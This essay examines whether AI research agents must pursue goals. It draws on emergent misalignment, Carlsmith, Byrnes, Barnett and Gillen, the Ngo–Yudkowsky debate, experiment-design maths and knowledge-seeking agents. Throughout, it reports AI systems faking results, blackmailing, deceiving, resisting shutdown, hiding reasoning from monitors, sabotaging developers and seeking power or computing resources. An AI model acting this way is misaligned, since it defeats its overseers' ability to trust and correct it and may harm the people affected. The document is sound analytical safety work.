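A misaligned model may not have a coherent malicious character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that Marks and colleagues' account doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether that character can fully explain what the model does.

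Something like human emotion may also add to the danger. The Decoder reports that Anthropic researchers identified internal patterns for different emotions in a model, and that the pattern for desperation pushed it towards shortcuts on programming tasks. The researchers also linked such patterns to blackmail, though only in an unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic says the released version rarely behaves that way. These patterns can affect what a model does even if it feels nothing. If the result carries over to research agents, an agent might become more likely to fake a result after repeated failed experiments.

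Some failures look much less human. Models have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and strings of near-gibberish can make them comply with requests they would normally refuse. Marks and colleagues treat these as flaws in how the model plays a character, like an author's factual mistake in a character's speech. That is plausible, but it makes their account hard to refute, because they can treat human-looking behaviour as evidence for it and dismiss strange behaviour as a bug.

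One of their own experiments is harder to explain away. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin to decide whether Claude would get a probability problem (heads) or have to plan how to poison a city's water (tails). The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before post-training, the model typically gave each result about a 50% chance across many variants of the experiment. Claude was writing the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences had somehow affected text outside the Assistant's own turns.

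Carlsmith finds that when models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, it has mostly been for reasons a human can follow, such as being helpful, staying harmless or finishing the task. He knows of no especially worrying case in which a model went rogue to pursue a really strange goal, though he says this could change fast. He also found some of the reasoning that Apollo Research and OpenAI published in their work on scheming rather creepy, and more like the product of an alien mind.

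The human resemblance may fade as developers use more reinforcement learning. AlphaZero, for example, had no human character to build on. Marks and colleagues did not see the resemblance weaken during 2025, when such training expanded greatly, but they think it could if developers train models on data people can't sense directly, such as genomic data or industrial sensor readings. Much of automated science would involve such data.

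### Refusing harmful actions for strange reasons

Carlsmith accepts much of the fear about alien motives. If a system pursues a long-term outcome hard enough, and that outcome differs even slightly from what people value, he expects the result to be nearly worthless by human standards. But human motives have flaws too, so copying them wouldn't solve the problem. By the usual argument, even a system with perfect long-term values would have a reason to seize control, because control would help it bring about a good future.

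His answer is to avoid building systems like that. He wants AI that follows instructions and refuses to go rogue, and he thinks the refusal should depend more on the action than on its results. Someone with a firm rule against lying won't tell a lie now, even if this means telling five lies later. A research agent of this kind could spend years working on a drug if instructed to, and accept shutdown if instructed to do that.

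Strangeness matters much less in such an agent. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would, yet they are reliable enough for many uses. Similarly, an agent's reasons for refusing can be odd as long as it refuses in the situations it actually meets. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that a system with many complicated preferences will probably have at least one that nothing can fully satisfy, which gives it some reason to take over. Carlsmith uses the same idea to reply that an aversion to the steps a takeover requires, or to the consequences of failing, could still outweigh that reason, especially if people have closed off the easiest routes.

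An agent with a goal has a reason to get around any rule that blocks it. If it must not lie, for example, it may find true statements that mislead people just as well. Carlsmith takes this problem seriously, and he agrees that alien motives make it worse by making behaviour harder to predict. We can be fairly confident that a chemist who refuses to make a nerve agent will also refuse to make its last precursor for a stranger. We can't be as sure about a machine whose refusal depends on some peculiar feature of the request. Human-like motives would make behaviour easier to predict even if they weren't especially good. Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on alien drives to restrain a system smarter than people.

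### A brain's way of learning without its social instincts

Byrnes fears a system that learns and plans like the brain but needn't have any human drives. He calls this "brain-like AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and expects it to replace language models eventually. His argument is therefore about the steps of thought, or the learning behind them.

Imitation shows most clearly the difference Byrnes has in mind. When a language model learns in pretraining that the next letter is "a", it learns to output "a" in that context. A brain doesn't turn predictions into actions this directly. Hearing someone speak improves your predictions about sounds, but speaking requires commands to your own mouth, and you copy the other person only if you want to. He traces that desire to rewards the brain has given itself for things like food when hungry or the approval of friends.

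A brain-like machine without social rewards would treat people's behaviour only as information. In Byrnes's example, someone sees Ahmed stand in a queue and get an ice cream. An observer with no social instincts learns that queuing leads to ice cream, and will queue if it wants some, but has no urge to fit in or to care whether Ahmed is happy. Such a machine could understand people well and still use them as tools.

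*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), also by Byrnes, describes how reward learning can then corrupt a harmless-sounding aim. An AI that starts with "it's good if the human is happy" can end up maximising the chance that the human is happy, which it might do by forcibly drugging them. One that starts with "it's bad to lie" can learn instead that it's bad to get caught lying.

Byrnes thinks language models have mostly avoided this because their abilities come from imitation. He illustrates this with invented figures for a model's chance of producing a difficult proof. The chance is 10^(−50) for an untrained network. Pretraining raises it to 0.1%, training on human or AI feedback to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30%. Pretraining thus accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 powers of ten gained. But reinforcement learning selects for success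 by any means, and Byrnes suspects that it makes models more willing to lie and cheat.

Byrnes also argued in February 2026 that imitation can't take a machine far beyond the human record, so superintelligence would have to come from reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce ruthless AI. Language models have since settled the Navier–Stokes problem, though they started from a strategy that people had published. Imitation may go further than Byrnes thought, or reinforcement learning may now contribute much more than in his example. By his reasoning, the second possibility would make the models more dangerous.

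In a comment on the essay, a reader asks why a model couldn't imitate the process by which people invent things, including their social instincts. Byrnes replies that a model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the learning in between in a way that would work for a new subject. An experiment could test that claim. If a model could learn new fields as people do, just from watching people learn, his case for a ruthless successor would be much weaker.

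His proposed remedy is to give the machine more human motives. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) considers copying two human rewards: one for believing that others are happy, and one for believing that they approve of you. Designers would leave out the enjoyment of enemies' suffering and the urge to pick fights. The first reward alone might lead the machine to put everyone on a heroin drip. The second should help, because in people it grows into pride in being honest and respecting others' wishes.

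Byrnes is not sure this would work. A machine might sympathize with teddy bears, or fail to sympathize with people. He also wonders whether human honesty depends on some small chance of getting caught, which a vastly more powerful machine wouldn't face. He imagines a pessimist and an optimist arguing about it, and neither clearly wins.

### Steps that people can follow

Some people think human-like reasoning would make AI safer. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a proposal from the AI company Conjecture, aims for systems that play chess well for the same reasons people do. Engineers would build a system from components that each do what a human reasoner would do at that step. A component could be a neural network or ordinary code, as long as it had no hidden side effects. Conjecture calls computation that works for reasons nobody understands "Magic", and wants engineers to use as little of it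 as possible and keep track of where it is.

Conjecture wants AI to follow the steps of human thought without having human motives, and expects that designers can mostly leave out emotions and desires. It argues that existing laws and institutions could cope with a system limited to human abilities, because societies have long experience of what people can do and how they go wrong. It doesn't claim that people are safe by nature.

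A reader's comment under the proposal disputes this, pointing out that human-led companies are racing each other to build AI despite the danger. *A response to Conjecture’s CoEm proposal* adds that a successful design would encourage others to copy the architecture without its safety properties. A laboratory could also run thousands of copies of a human-level reasoner, which together would have abilities that no human institution has had to deal with.

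The restriction would greatly limit AI's usefulness to science. It would probably rule out AlphaFold, whose inner workings are mostly Magic in Conjecture's sense. Conjecture admits that its route is slower, and compares it to Deep Blue, the chess computer, which took a lot of specialised human work and was far weaker than AlphaZero.

Language models offer a similar benefit with less effort when they write their reasoning in plain language, because overseers can read it and look for signs of a harmful plan. Further training might replace the plain language with neuralese, a private language that helps the model solve problems but that people can't understand. Marks and colleagues think the text should stay readable if the model treats it as the Assistant's own thoughts, but they don't know whether it does.

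Readable text can also misdescribe the computation, as when Claude gave a wrong account of how it had added 36 and 59. An agent on a long research task is easier to monitor than a model doing a short sum, because it has to rely on its notes for many intermediate results, and a plan lasting several days is harder to keep out of them. People can also check steps that don't resemble human thinking. For example, a proof in Lean is less like a mathematician's thinking than an ordinary written proof is, but it is much easier to verify.

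### Systems that seem to be someone

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, worries in *Seemingly conscious AI is coming* (2025) about AI that appears to have a self. He fears that people will believe so firmly in conscious AI that they will campaign for AI rights and even citizenship, and he considers the question of whether AI can really be conscious a distraction from the effects of the illusion. *Microsoft AI CEO Suleyman is worried about ‘AI psychosis’* (Nolan, 2025) reports a related fear about users who lose touch with reality after long conversations with chatbots.

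A lasting memory is a large part of the illusion. Reece (2025) quotes Suleyman, who describes a system that remembers its past and claims to have experiences, then asks how it would feel to delete it. Laboratory staff who had worked with such a system for a year might be reluctant to shut it down, or might trust its interpretation of an ambiguous result too much.

Suleyman's remedy, quoted in Willison (2025), is to build AI that presents itself only as AI and never claims to suffer, to feel shame or jealousy, or to want a life of its own. A research tool could be built this way with little loss. It needs a record of which hypotheses have failed, but that record doesn't have to include a story about itself. Leaving out that story might also make the tool easier to manage, since Hao and Ho's models changed what they protected when they learned a different account of what "I" meant.

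Marks and colleagues see a risk in training a model to deny having feelings. The model has learned from human writing that people in the Assistant's position usually have feelings, so this training may teach it that the Assistant is hiding them, and make it more deceptive in general. They consider, as one alternative, a standard reply stating that nobody knows whether AI systems have emotions and that the model's developers trained it to give this reply. They don't claim to know which approach is best.

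### Systems that might be someone

Suleyman's advice would prevent a false impression of suffering, but it would also hide real suffering. If a research system were a person, or something close to one, making it work without its consent would wrong it, even if it sounded contented. Thinking in human-like steps gives little reason for this concern. BACON used some of the same rules of thumb as people who found Kepler's law, and nobody thinks its programmers owed it anything. Motives matter more, because a being with wishes can have them frustrated, and one with a lasting self can also lose its future.

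Anthropic considers it plausible, though highly uncertain, that its models have experiences or moral status. Marks and colleagues, who work there, add a practical reason for treating the models well. If a model represents the Assistant as a human-like worker forced into menial labour, it may also represent the Assistant as resentful, as a human would be, and the Assistant may then sabotage its developer. This could happen even if the model felt nothing. The researchers recommend treating the Assistant as though it had moral status, and not using it in ways that no plausible character would agree to.

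Another suggestion is to give models new kinds of character to learn from, such as an AI that is comfortable with shutdown, with having many copies and with forgetting. This is good engineering if the system has no experiences. But if it is a person, designing it to be happy in its service looks like a further wrong, since people would object to raising a child that way.

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours, roughly the scale of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort, would together do about a century of labour. This isn't a concern with AlphaFold, which has no wishes and no lasting self. At the other extreme, an emulated human brain would have motives that are easier to understand than any other machine's, but it would object to unpaid work and deletion just as the person it came from would.

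## Does hard research require pursuing goals?

In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, Barnett and Gillen (2024) argue that any system able to do the hardest research must steer towards outcomes, so a tool without motives, such as AlphaFold, can't do it. Both were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, but they wrote for themselves.

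They mean projects that would take many people several years, such as the Manhattan Project or curing cancer. The AI they discuss would speed up such work about thirtyfold, which amounts to doing 97% of it. They accept that an AI can be both useful and safe if it does easier tasks, such as writing simple code.

### The argument from obstacles

Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. In hard, new research nobody knows the steps in advance, so people can only describe the result they want.
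2. The work runs into many different obstacles that nobody has foreseen, and a solver can't have memorised an answer to each.
3. The solver must therefore notice obstacles as they arise and find ways round them.
4. A way round an obstacle is good only if it still leads to the result, so the solver must be able to tell which actions lead there.
5. A system that reliably does all this is, to a good approximation, choosing its actions to bring about an outcome.

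Nobody can write exact instructions for curing cancer the way they can for baking a cake. The most anyone can specify is the result, such as a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed. A researcher must then work out the steps, and recalling known methods isn't enough. The weapons scientists at Los Alamos had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which find approximate answers by random sampling, because existing techniques couldn't handle their calculations.

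Planning a long project entirely in advance is impractical. Suppose a project has 20 stages, each with 10 possible outcomes. If the right response depends on everything that has happened so far, a complete plan must cover 10²⁰ possible histories. A solver that waits to see what happens has to work out only 20 responses. The numbers are invented, but Barnett and Gillen rely on the same kind of reduction in work when they argue that a capable system will have a general method for getting round obstacles instead of a store of ready-made answers.

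They define the pursuit of an outcome using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. A goal is purely about outcomes if

I(actions; success | final state) ≈ 0

where the vertical bar means "given". Once you know that the patient is cured, learning which drug the system chose tells you nothing more about whether it succeeded. A rule such as "never treat a patient without consent" is different, because you can't tell from the patient's health whether the system obeyed it. A system may have goals of both kinds, but Barnett and Gillen expect the ones about outcomes to drive most of its problem solving.

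A system can pursue outcomes approximately, and to different degrees. People often give up before they succeed, yet they pursue outcomes well enough to have reshaped the planet. A walking robot may recover from a gentle poke but not from a fall. Barnett and Gillen claim only that a system able to do hard research must pursue outcomes to a high enough degree, not that it would stop at nothing.

This is convincing as a description of behaviour. If a system kept reaching the same result despite a hundred unfamiliar obstacles, we could predict it very well by assuming that it was aiming at that result. But the result could be a finished proof or a change in the world, such as a patient's recovery. Barnett and Gillen's examples of hard projects include both the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Apollo Program. A system could steer towards a proof without choosing anything for its effect on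 the world, but nobody could steer a rocket to the Moon that way. Most replies to their argument depend on this difference.

### Red cars and blue cars

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, had argued with Yudkowsky about much the same question in a written conversation that Soares moderated in September 2021. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a machine could become very good at science without also becoming good at taking control.

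Ngo pointed out that evolution did very little to shape human brains for science but a great deal to shape them for gaining power, because our ancestors lived in groups where power was an advantage. Human science is therefore easier for a machine to match than human scheming, and an AI as good at science as Einstein should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. He added that genes can't carry what parents have learned, so every child has to start again, and this favoured flexible learners who could look after themselves. Developers, by contrast, can give a network the accumulated knowledge directly.

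Yudkowsky agreed that science was easier in a broad sense, but thought people would overestimate how far they could push it without getting the rest, because they don't know what the two skills have in common. He compared them to driving red cars and blue cars. Everything a system learns from driving only red cars will also work on blue ones. A designer might get it to refuse to drive blue cars, but shouldn't expect it to be unable to. Similarly, evolution selected people for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, and the same brains later built nuclear power plants without ever having been selected for it.

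The handaxe example is good evidence that skills transfer, but it only shows that animals already good at scheming became scientists. The worry about research tools is that tools good at science will become schemers. Transfer might work equally well in both directions, as it does with the cars, but we can't learn from human history whether it does.

The car analogy also concerns ability more than motive. Yudkowsky said that a red-car driver need never have driven a blue car, and that the danger comes if its thinking happens to get pointed that way. So even if he is right about the shared core, a research system would have the skills to take control but not necessarily the goal of doing so, which would have to come from something else.

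Ngo also suggested that persistence might be a separate skill. An agent trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days might be excellent at those but lose track of its work after a month, because nothing in training had rewarded a longer memory. Yudkowsky replied that AI systems can exceed limits of this kind. He recalled a language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens that could then handle about 4,000.

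### Keeping the search inside a formal domain

Ngo and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing about mathematics. Yudkowsky noted that human mathematicians pursue goals all the time, since they prove one result to prove another. Even so, he thought it plausible that someone could build a superhuman theorem prover that wasn't an agent. It might combine a vast memory for shallow patterns with an outside search program, like AlphaZero's, to guide it.

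A reader made a broader version of this point in the comments on the report's online edition, *Without fundamental advances misalignment and catastrophe*. A chess program chooses strong moves but does nothing to stop people from switching it off, because it optimises only within the game. Training even discourages it from modelling anything outside the game, since that would use computing power that could go into chess. The reader thought that developers could train a scientific AI in the same way, by rewarding insights without regard to what happens to them afterwards.

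Gillen accepted this for chess and formal proofs, where people can write down exactly what counts as a solution. He replied that for a disease, designers only know how to define success by whether the patient is later alive, healthy and not traumatised, though another definition might exist. He also doubted that a system could judge "scientific value" without considering what the knowledge was for.

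Despite this disagreement, the two agreed that, leaving aside misuse by people, a system is directly dangerous if it chooses an output *because of* the effects that output will have on the future. This criterion separates searching in thought from acting on the world better than a list of tools would. A theorem prover may examine a billion possible steps, but it judges each by whether it brings the proof closer. The proof may later change the world, but the prover didn't choose the steps for that reason.

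An AI is harder to confine when it works on cures than when it works on proofs. Yudkowsky gave three reasons why science is more troublesome than theorem proving. People, rather than a machine, have to judge the results, the system has to form hypotheses about the real world, and on many accounts of science it also has to think up experiments. He considered analyzing data that others have collected, such as old records from a particle collider, more dangerous than mathematics but perhaps less dangerous than active science.

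Some of the work on a cure can still be done in a formal domain. A program can search for molecules that fit a particular protein, using a simulation to score them, without modelling the patient. But a molecule that fits in the simulation may be poisonous or never reach the tumour. Developers can add a score for each problem they know about. When a problem turns up that nobody thought to score, someone has to look outside the simulation and decide what to do. By Barnett and Gillen's argument, this step requires a goal.

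### Writing a plan instead of carrying it out

Elsewhere in the conversation, Ngo proposed a system that writes plans for people to read and never acts on them. Yudkowsky asked how it would select the plans. If it chooses the ones that would work when people followed them, the people are one of the steps between the plan and its result. A dangerous DNA sequence is just as dangerous whether a person or the computer emails it to a laboratory.

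In Ngo's refined version, the planner would receive a description of a hypothetical situation and work out what would achieve a given goal there, without trying to achieve anything in its own situation. Yudkowsky agreed that this was coherent and might be somewhat safer. But he pointed out that anyone could describe the real world to it as the hypothetical one, and that one more line of code could then turn the planner into an agent. Self-AIXI takes a similarly small step from prediction to agency when it selects among its predictions by reward.

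Gillen raised a related problem in the online discussion. A system that designs a fusion rocket has to avoid designs that would fail because of a weakness in the metal, and it can hardly do so without considering what would happen if someone built them. He allowed one "(kind of) loophole", which is to have the system design for an imaginary world. That world would have to be similar enough to ours for the rocket to work in both, but different enough that a bad goal there wouldn't produce effective action here. The reader he was debating had something like this in mind, and advised against putting too much into the simulated world. A simulation for designing a fusion reactor, for example, probably shouldn't contain detailed information about people who might try to stop the reactor from being built.

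A proof is finished once it is written, and a checker can test every line without trusting the author. A plan for curing a disease still has to be carried out over years, and some of it will go wrong. People can return to the planner at every obstacle, which is slow but gives them repeated chances to stop, or they can put the planner in charge, which makes it an agent.

Repeated consultation improves safety if people understand what they are approving. Yudkowsky's example works because nobody can tell what a DNA sequence does by looking at it. A doctor, however, can read a clinical trial plan and refuse to run it. The benefit shrinks as plans become harder to follow, and also if the planner considers how to win approval. Ngo hoped that training could produce a system that spent 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on influencing the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied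 that if a system designing tiny machines spent 1% of its time on how to kill its operators, that would be enough to kill them.

### Steering one's own reasoning

A researcher who drops a failed approach and tries another may be directing only their own thoughts. A machine could likewise divide a problem into parts, abandon dead ends and return to its main question without having a goal for anything outside its own reasoning.

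Soares doubts that these habits would stay confined to the tasks they are meant for. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, written by Holden Karnofsky after a long exchange with Soares in late 2022, considers a deliberately simple case. Developers build a language model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3, then train it with about ten episodes of reinforcement learning to act exactly as a safety researcher would. The researcher, Alice, studies what individual neurons in a network do. Karnofsky and Soares agree that a perfect imitation of her would be safe.

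A model that has seen Alice analyse ten neurons might analyse a thousand in the same way. But when Alice runs out of neurons, her instructions don't cover what to do next. Soares thinks an imitator without deeper skills would then wander, perhaps decoding the first neuron again. To do what Alice would do, it must have learned the skills she relies on when she is stuck, such as forming a picture of the whole problem, keeping her options open, and finding and removing obstacles. These skills are useful for almost any goal, and Soares expects a model to learn them long before it reliably learns Alice's scruples.

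Alice would also ask herself what she was really trying to achieve. Soares thought it was hard to separate revising a research plan from revising the aims behind it, so a model that had learned to revise its plans might also revise its aims and end up with ones nobody intended. He was about 85% confident in this general danger. Karnofsky thought it possible but much less likely, at least for some ways of training a model.

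Many of the agents that Ríos-García and colleagues studied wandered, collecting a result and then carrying on as if they hadn't. Better steering of their own reasoning would have helped them. It is less clear that an agent that steers its own reasoning must also try to control things outside it. A general habit of removing obstacles is harmless in a proof, where an obstacle is usually a missing step and removing it means proving something. The same habit is alarming in the search for a cure, where the obstacle may be an ethics committee, a rival project's claim on the laboratory, or a manager who wants to stop the work.

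Even mathematics has one obstacle of the second kind. Barnett noted in the online discussion that an AI that wanted to run particular computations might act in the real world to get more computing power. A prover that has used up its allotted computing power can stop, ask for more or try to take more. To keep its reasoning on the theorem, it must therefore also accept whatever computing power it has.

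### Is science special?

In November 2022 Eleni Angelou expected that an AI able to generate new science would be an agent. She thought it would have to write hypotheses, choose among them, design experiments and evaluate the results, and that training it to do all this would produce a system that had goals and understood its own situation. She started a project to investigate this, and in 2023 she and three colleagues studied science models at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams research the risks of AI.

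The team found that existing systems were tools for parts of the job. AlphaFold and a drug-discovery program called AtomNet recognised patterns but didn't propose explanations. GPT-4 could design reasonable experiments, especially when they asked it for several designs and had it criticise them.

The team also gave GPT-4 a puzzle adapted from research on children, in which a machine lights up if at least one of the objects on it is a "blicket". GPT-4 saw four demonstrations involving nine objects, could run up to ten tests, and then had to say which objects were blickets. When it kept informal notes, it got all nine right in 1 trial out of 25. It succeeded in 3 when it kept structured notes in a format it chose, and in 11 when the team gave it the best format from those earlier trials. The difference between 1 and 3 could be chance, but 11 is a clear improvement. GPT-4 had the same goal every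 time, so the gain came from better records, not a stronger goal. But the team didn't measure agency, so we can't tell from this experiment whether Angelou's original suspicion was right.

She changed her mind because she couldn't explain why carrying out an experiment would make a system an agent but following a recipe wouldn't. Cooking also requires continuity and the ability to cope when something goes wrong. After thinking about it for a long time, she had found no good reason to treat science differently, and she took this as evidence that there wasn't one.

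This didn't make her more optimistic. She came to think that science and taking control draw on much the same problem-solving ability, as Yudkowsky had said, and that she had underestimated how dangerous scientific results could be in themselves. She had also hoped for AI scientists that knew only technical subjects, but gave up that hope because current language models are trained on text from the internet.

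Her question about cooking could be answered in two ways. Perhaps neither cooking nor science requires an agent, or perhaps both do when the cook has to improvise. Barnett and Gillen could accept the second answer. They define a hard task by its huge number of possible approaches, its dependence on an outcome, its novelty and the variety of skills it needs. Founding a large company might fit that definition as well as curing a disease does. Angelou's change of mind therefore counts against the idea that science has some special power to create agents, but it leaves their argument intact. It also suggests that whether a task is scientific is a poor guide to how agentic a tool must be. Following a fixed laboratory protocol, for example, may need less agency than cooking dinner from whatever is in the fridge.

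### The AI proofs of 2026

The Navier–Stokes proof fits the first part of Barnett and Gillen's argument well. OpenAI's agents had a fixed target and got past an obstacle that had stopped the strategy's inventors, so the agents couldn't have copied the solution from the published work. In that sense, they steered towards an outcome.

But the proof doesn't show that only agents could have found it. To test that, someone would have to give the same problem to an equally capable system without a lasting goal and see whether it failed. The hundreds of results that followed don't settle the question either, because most came from single agents that were also working towards targets people had set.

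The proofs don't settle the dispute between Ngo and Yudkowsky either, because both would have predicted success in mathematics. Ngo expected machines to become far better than people at understanding the world before they became far better at seeking power, and progress in mathematics has so far fit that expectation. But Yudkowsky had already said that skill at proving theorems would probably be relatively slow to turn into skill at taking control. Their disagreement is about research that deals with the physical world and the people in it.

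The successful systems were not much like the harmless mathematician Yudkowsky had imagined either, which had shallow patterns and a separate search program. Their answers were formal, but they could read a stored copy of the internet, so their knowledge extended beyond a formal domain. FunSearch is a better example of confined search, though its results were more modest.

A valid proof is also poor evidence of its author's goals. A system that cared only about the theorem and one that wanted to earn people's trust and later abuse it could write the same proof, and Lean would accept it from either. Mathematicians can still rely on the theorem without knowing what the system wanted. Doctors have no equivalent of Lean for a machine-designed treatment, so they have to find out how it affects patients.

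## Does choosing experiments make a system an agent?

Finding out how a machine-designed treatment affects patients means choosing what to try, on whom and in what order. An experiment is an action that uses materials and time and can harm its subject. If an agent is anything that can pursue goals by choosing actions, then a system that picks its own experiments seems to be an agent by definition. But the ways of picking them range from little more than arithmetic to planning months ahead.

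### How much an experiment should teach

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a set of rival hypotheses with probabilities p, it is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, and a certainty has an entropy of 0. The expected information gain of an experiment is the fall in entropy that the experimenter should expect from seeing the result:

expected information gain = H(now) − Σ P(result) × H(after that result)

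The sum covers every possible result. The answer is also the Bayesian surprise that the experiment would produce on average.

Suppose a doctor thinks two diseases are equally likely to be the cause of a patient's symptoms, and can choose among three tests.

| Test | Chance of a positive result with disease 1 | Chance with disease 2 | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 bits |
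| Questionnaire | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.03 bits |
| Operation that permanently damages the liver | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.92 bits |

Whatever the blood test shows, the doctor will be 90% sure of one disease afterwards. That leaves an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the test gains 0.53 bits of information. The questionnaire leaves the doctor only 60% sure, so it gains almost none.

The formula ranks the operation first because it leaves out the damage to the liver. To change the ranking, someone has to subtract a penalty for that damage of more than 0.39 bits, the operation's lead over the blood test. The data can't supply the penalty, so it has to come from a human preference, as with the classifier that counts tumour cases double. Planning several tests ahead also helps the patient in this case because, if the errors are independent, four blood tests together yield about 0.92 bits, as much as the operation.

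A program that prints this table has hardly acted at all. The doctor can ignore it.

### A robot scientist with a price list

*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) describes a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose and carried out experiments, and used the results to choose the next ones. It had to work out which gene was responsible for which enzyme in the pathway that makes certain amino acids. A yeast strain that lacks one of these genes grows poorly unless the experimenter adds a chemical that the missing enzyme would have helped to make, so each result rules out some hypotheses. Biologists had already studied this pathway well, so the team could check the robot's answers.

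In Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, the robot could choose from 360 possible experiments, each combining one of eight genes with one or two of nine chemicals. The chemicals' relative prices ran from 10 to 9,375. Running every experiment would have taken more than 180 days, but the team allowed five rounds, or ten days.

Sverchkov and Craven (2017), in *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*, set out the rule behind the robot's choices. It minimises the expected cost, EC, of getting from the current hypotheses, M, to a single one:

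EC(M) = min over experiments of [cost + P(positive) × EC(M if positive) + P(negative) × EC(M if negative)]

An exact answer would require going through every possible sequence of experiments and results, which would take far too long. The robot instead used the remaining entropy to estimate how many more experiments it would need, and multiplied that number by their average cost.

Suppose four hypotheses are equally likely and later experiments cost an average of 100 each. One experiment costs 10 and separates one hypothesis from the other three. There is a 75% chance that three will remain, which counts as two more experiments under the rule, so the expected total is 10 + 0.75 × 200 = 160. Another experiment costs 50 but splits the hypotheses into two pairs. One more experiment will then be enough, so the total is 50 + 100 = 150, which makes the more expensive experiment the better choice.

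This strategy cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. In earlier tests, it did about as well as graduate students in computer science and biology, in cost and number of trials. The robot, named Adam, later tested 20 hypotheses about enzymes whose genes were supposedly unknown, and confirmed 12 that had no previous evidence. A literature search showed that six of the hypotheses already had strong evidence.

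Adam was strongly goal-directed, but like a chess engine, only within a narrow range of actions. It had a goal, planned ahead and acted without human approval. In the 2004 trial, it could choose from only 360 actions, all of them ways of growing yeast. For five of the eight genes, it couldn't narrow the answer down to one enzyme because the chemicals needed to tell the candidates apart weren't available. A graduate student might have ordered more chemicals or thought of a different kind of test.

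### Looking more than one step ahead

The simplest way to choose experiments is to rank them by how much information each would provide on its own, run the top one, and rank them again using the result. But sometimes a valuable experiment provides no useful information on its own. Suppose a chemist wants to know which of two equally likely metals is in a sample. A meter swings left for one and right for the other, but there is a 50% chance that someone has wired it backwards. Reading the meter alone reveals nothing about the metal, and neither does checking the wiring with a known sample. Doing both identifies the metal, a gain of one bit. A system that scores each step separately by how much it helps identify the metal would give both steps zero, while one that plans two steps ahead would give the pair a positive score.

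In the longer plan, the wiring check is valuable only because of what it makes possible later. A bigger budget, access to a second laboratory, and staying switched on until the experiment ends are valuable for the same reason. The chemist learns nothing about the metal from any of these, so a one-step ranker has no reason to seek them, but a long-range planner does if it has some way of getting them. Instrumental subgoals can therefore arise even from a harmless goal like finding something out.

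Researchers can't avoid the problem by ranking one step at a time without losing the efficiency of planning. Sverchkov and Craven describe a program called MEED, which selects yeast experiments in batches. It chooses each experiment for what it adds to those already in the batch. In a simulation, this was much more efficient than taking the experiments with the best individual scores, some of which may reveal the same thing. But MEED, like Adam, had no way of getting a bigger budget. It could only decide which genes to alter and which conditions to set.

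### Agents whose only goal is to learn

The computer scientist Laurent Orseau and his colleagues studied what would happen if an agent with unlimited computing power planned a long way ahead and cared about nothing except knowledge. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, started from AIXI and replaced its reward with a measure of how many possible environments it has ruled out:

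utility = −(total prior weight of the environments that still fit the observations)

If eight environments start out equally likely and the agent's observations rule out six, the total weight of the remaining environments falls from 1 to 1/4, and the utility rises from −1 to −1/4. The agent counts only what it will know at some distant future time.

Ring and Orseau gave the knowledge-seeking agent and three others a "delusion box", a device for rewriting their own inputs. An agent that seeks reward uses the box to show itself the maximum reward. One with a specific goal shows itself false evidence of success, and one that seeks correct predictions gives itself inputs that are easy to predict. Ring and Orseau argue that only the knowledge-seeking agent would not keep using the box. Orseau explains in MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) that this agent already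 knows anything it could put in the box, so it can't learn from it. This property is attractive in a research tool, since faking a good result is a common form of reward hacking.

Orseau admitted that the early version, like the curious game-playing programs, could get stuck watching noise. To solve this problem, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter developed an agent that seeks information gain in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013), since pure noise brings no Bayesian surprise. *AIXIjs* (2017) demonstrates the difference in a simulated grid. When the designers put a source of random signals next to the starting point, agents that sought improbable observations stopped exploring and watched it, while an agent that sought information gain ignored it.

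Fixing the noise problem doesn't make the agent safe. Ring and Orseau expect the knowledge-seeking agent to try to survive and prevent changes to its code, because otherwise it might stop choosing informative actions. The later version avoids inescapable traps. Being switched off for good would presumably count as one, though the paper doesn't show this.

These papers don't examine whether such agents would collect money or laboratories. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that money, energy and computing power make an agent better at pursuing any end, though it concedes that the argument involves a good deal of idealisation. The argument fits the pursuit of knowledge well, because a bigger telescope or another thousand processors would let the agent distinguish hypotheses that it otherwise couldn't. A far-sighted knowledge-seeker would therefore have a reason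 to acquire resources whenever doing so would increase how much it learns overall.

An agent that sought only information would also have no reason to spare anyone. *Godseed* (2014) calls the goal of extracting more information "rather ruthless". In the doctor's example, such an agent would place no value on the patient's liver. It might find people fascinating and still harm them, as researchers do with laboratory mice.

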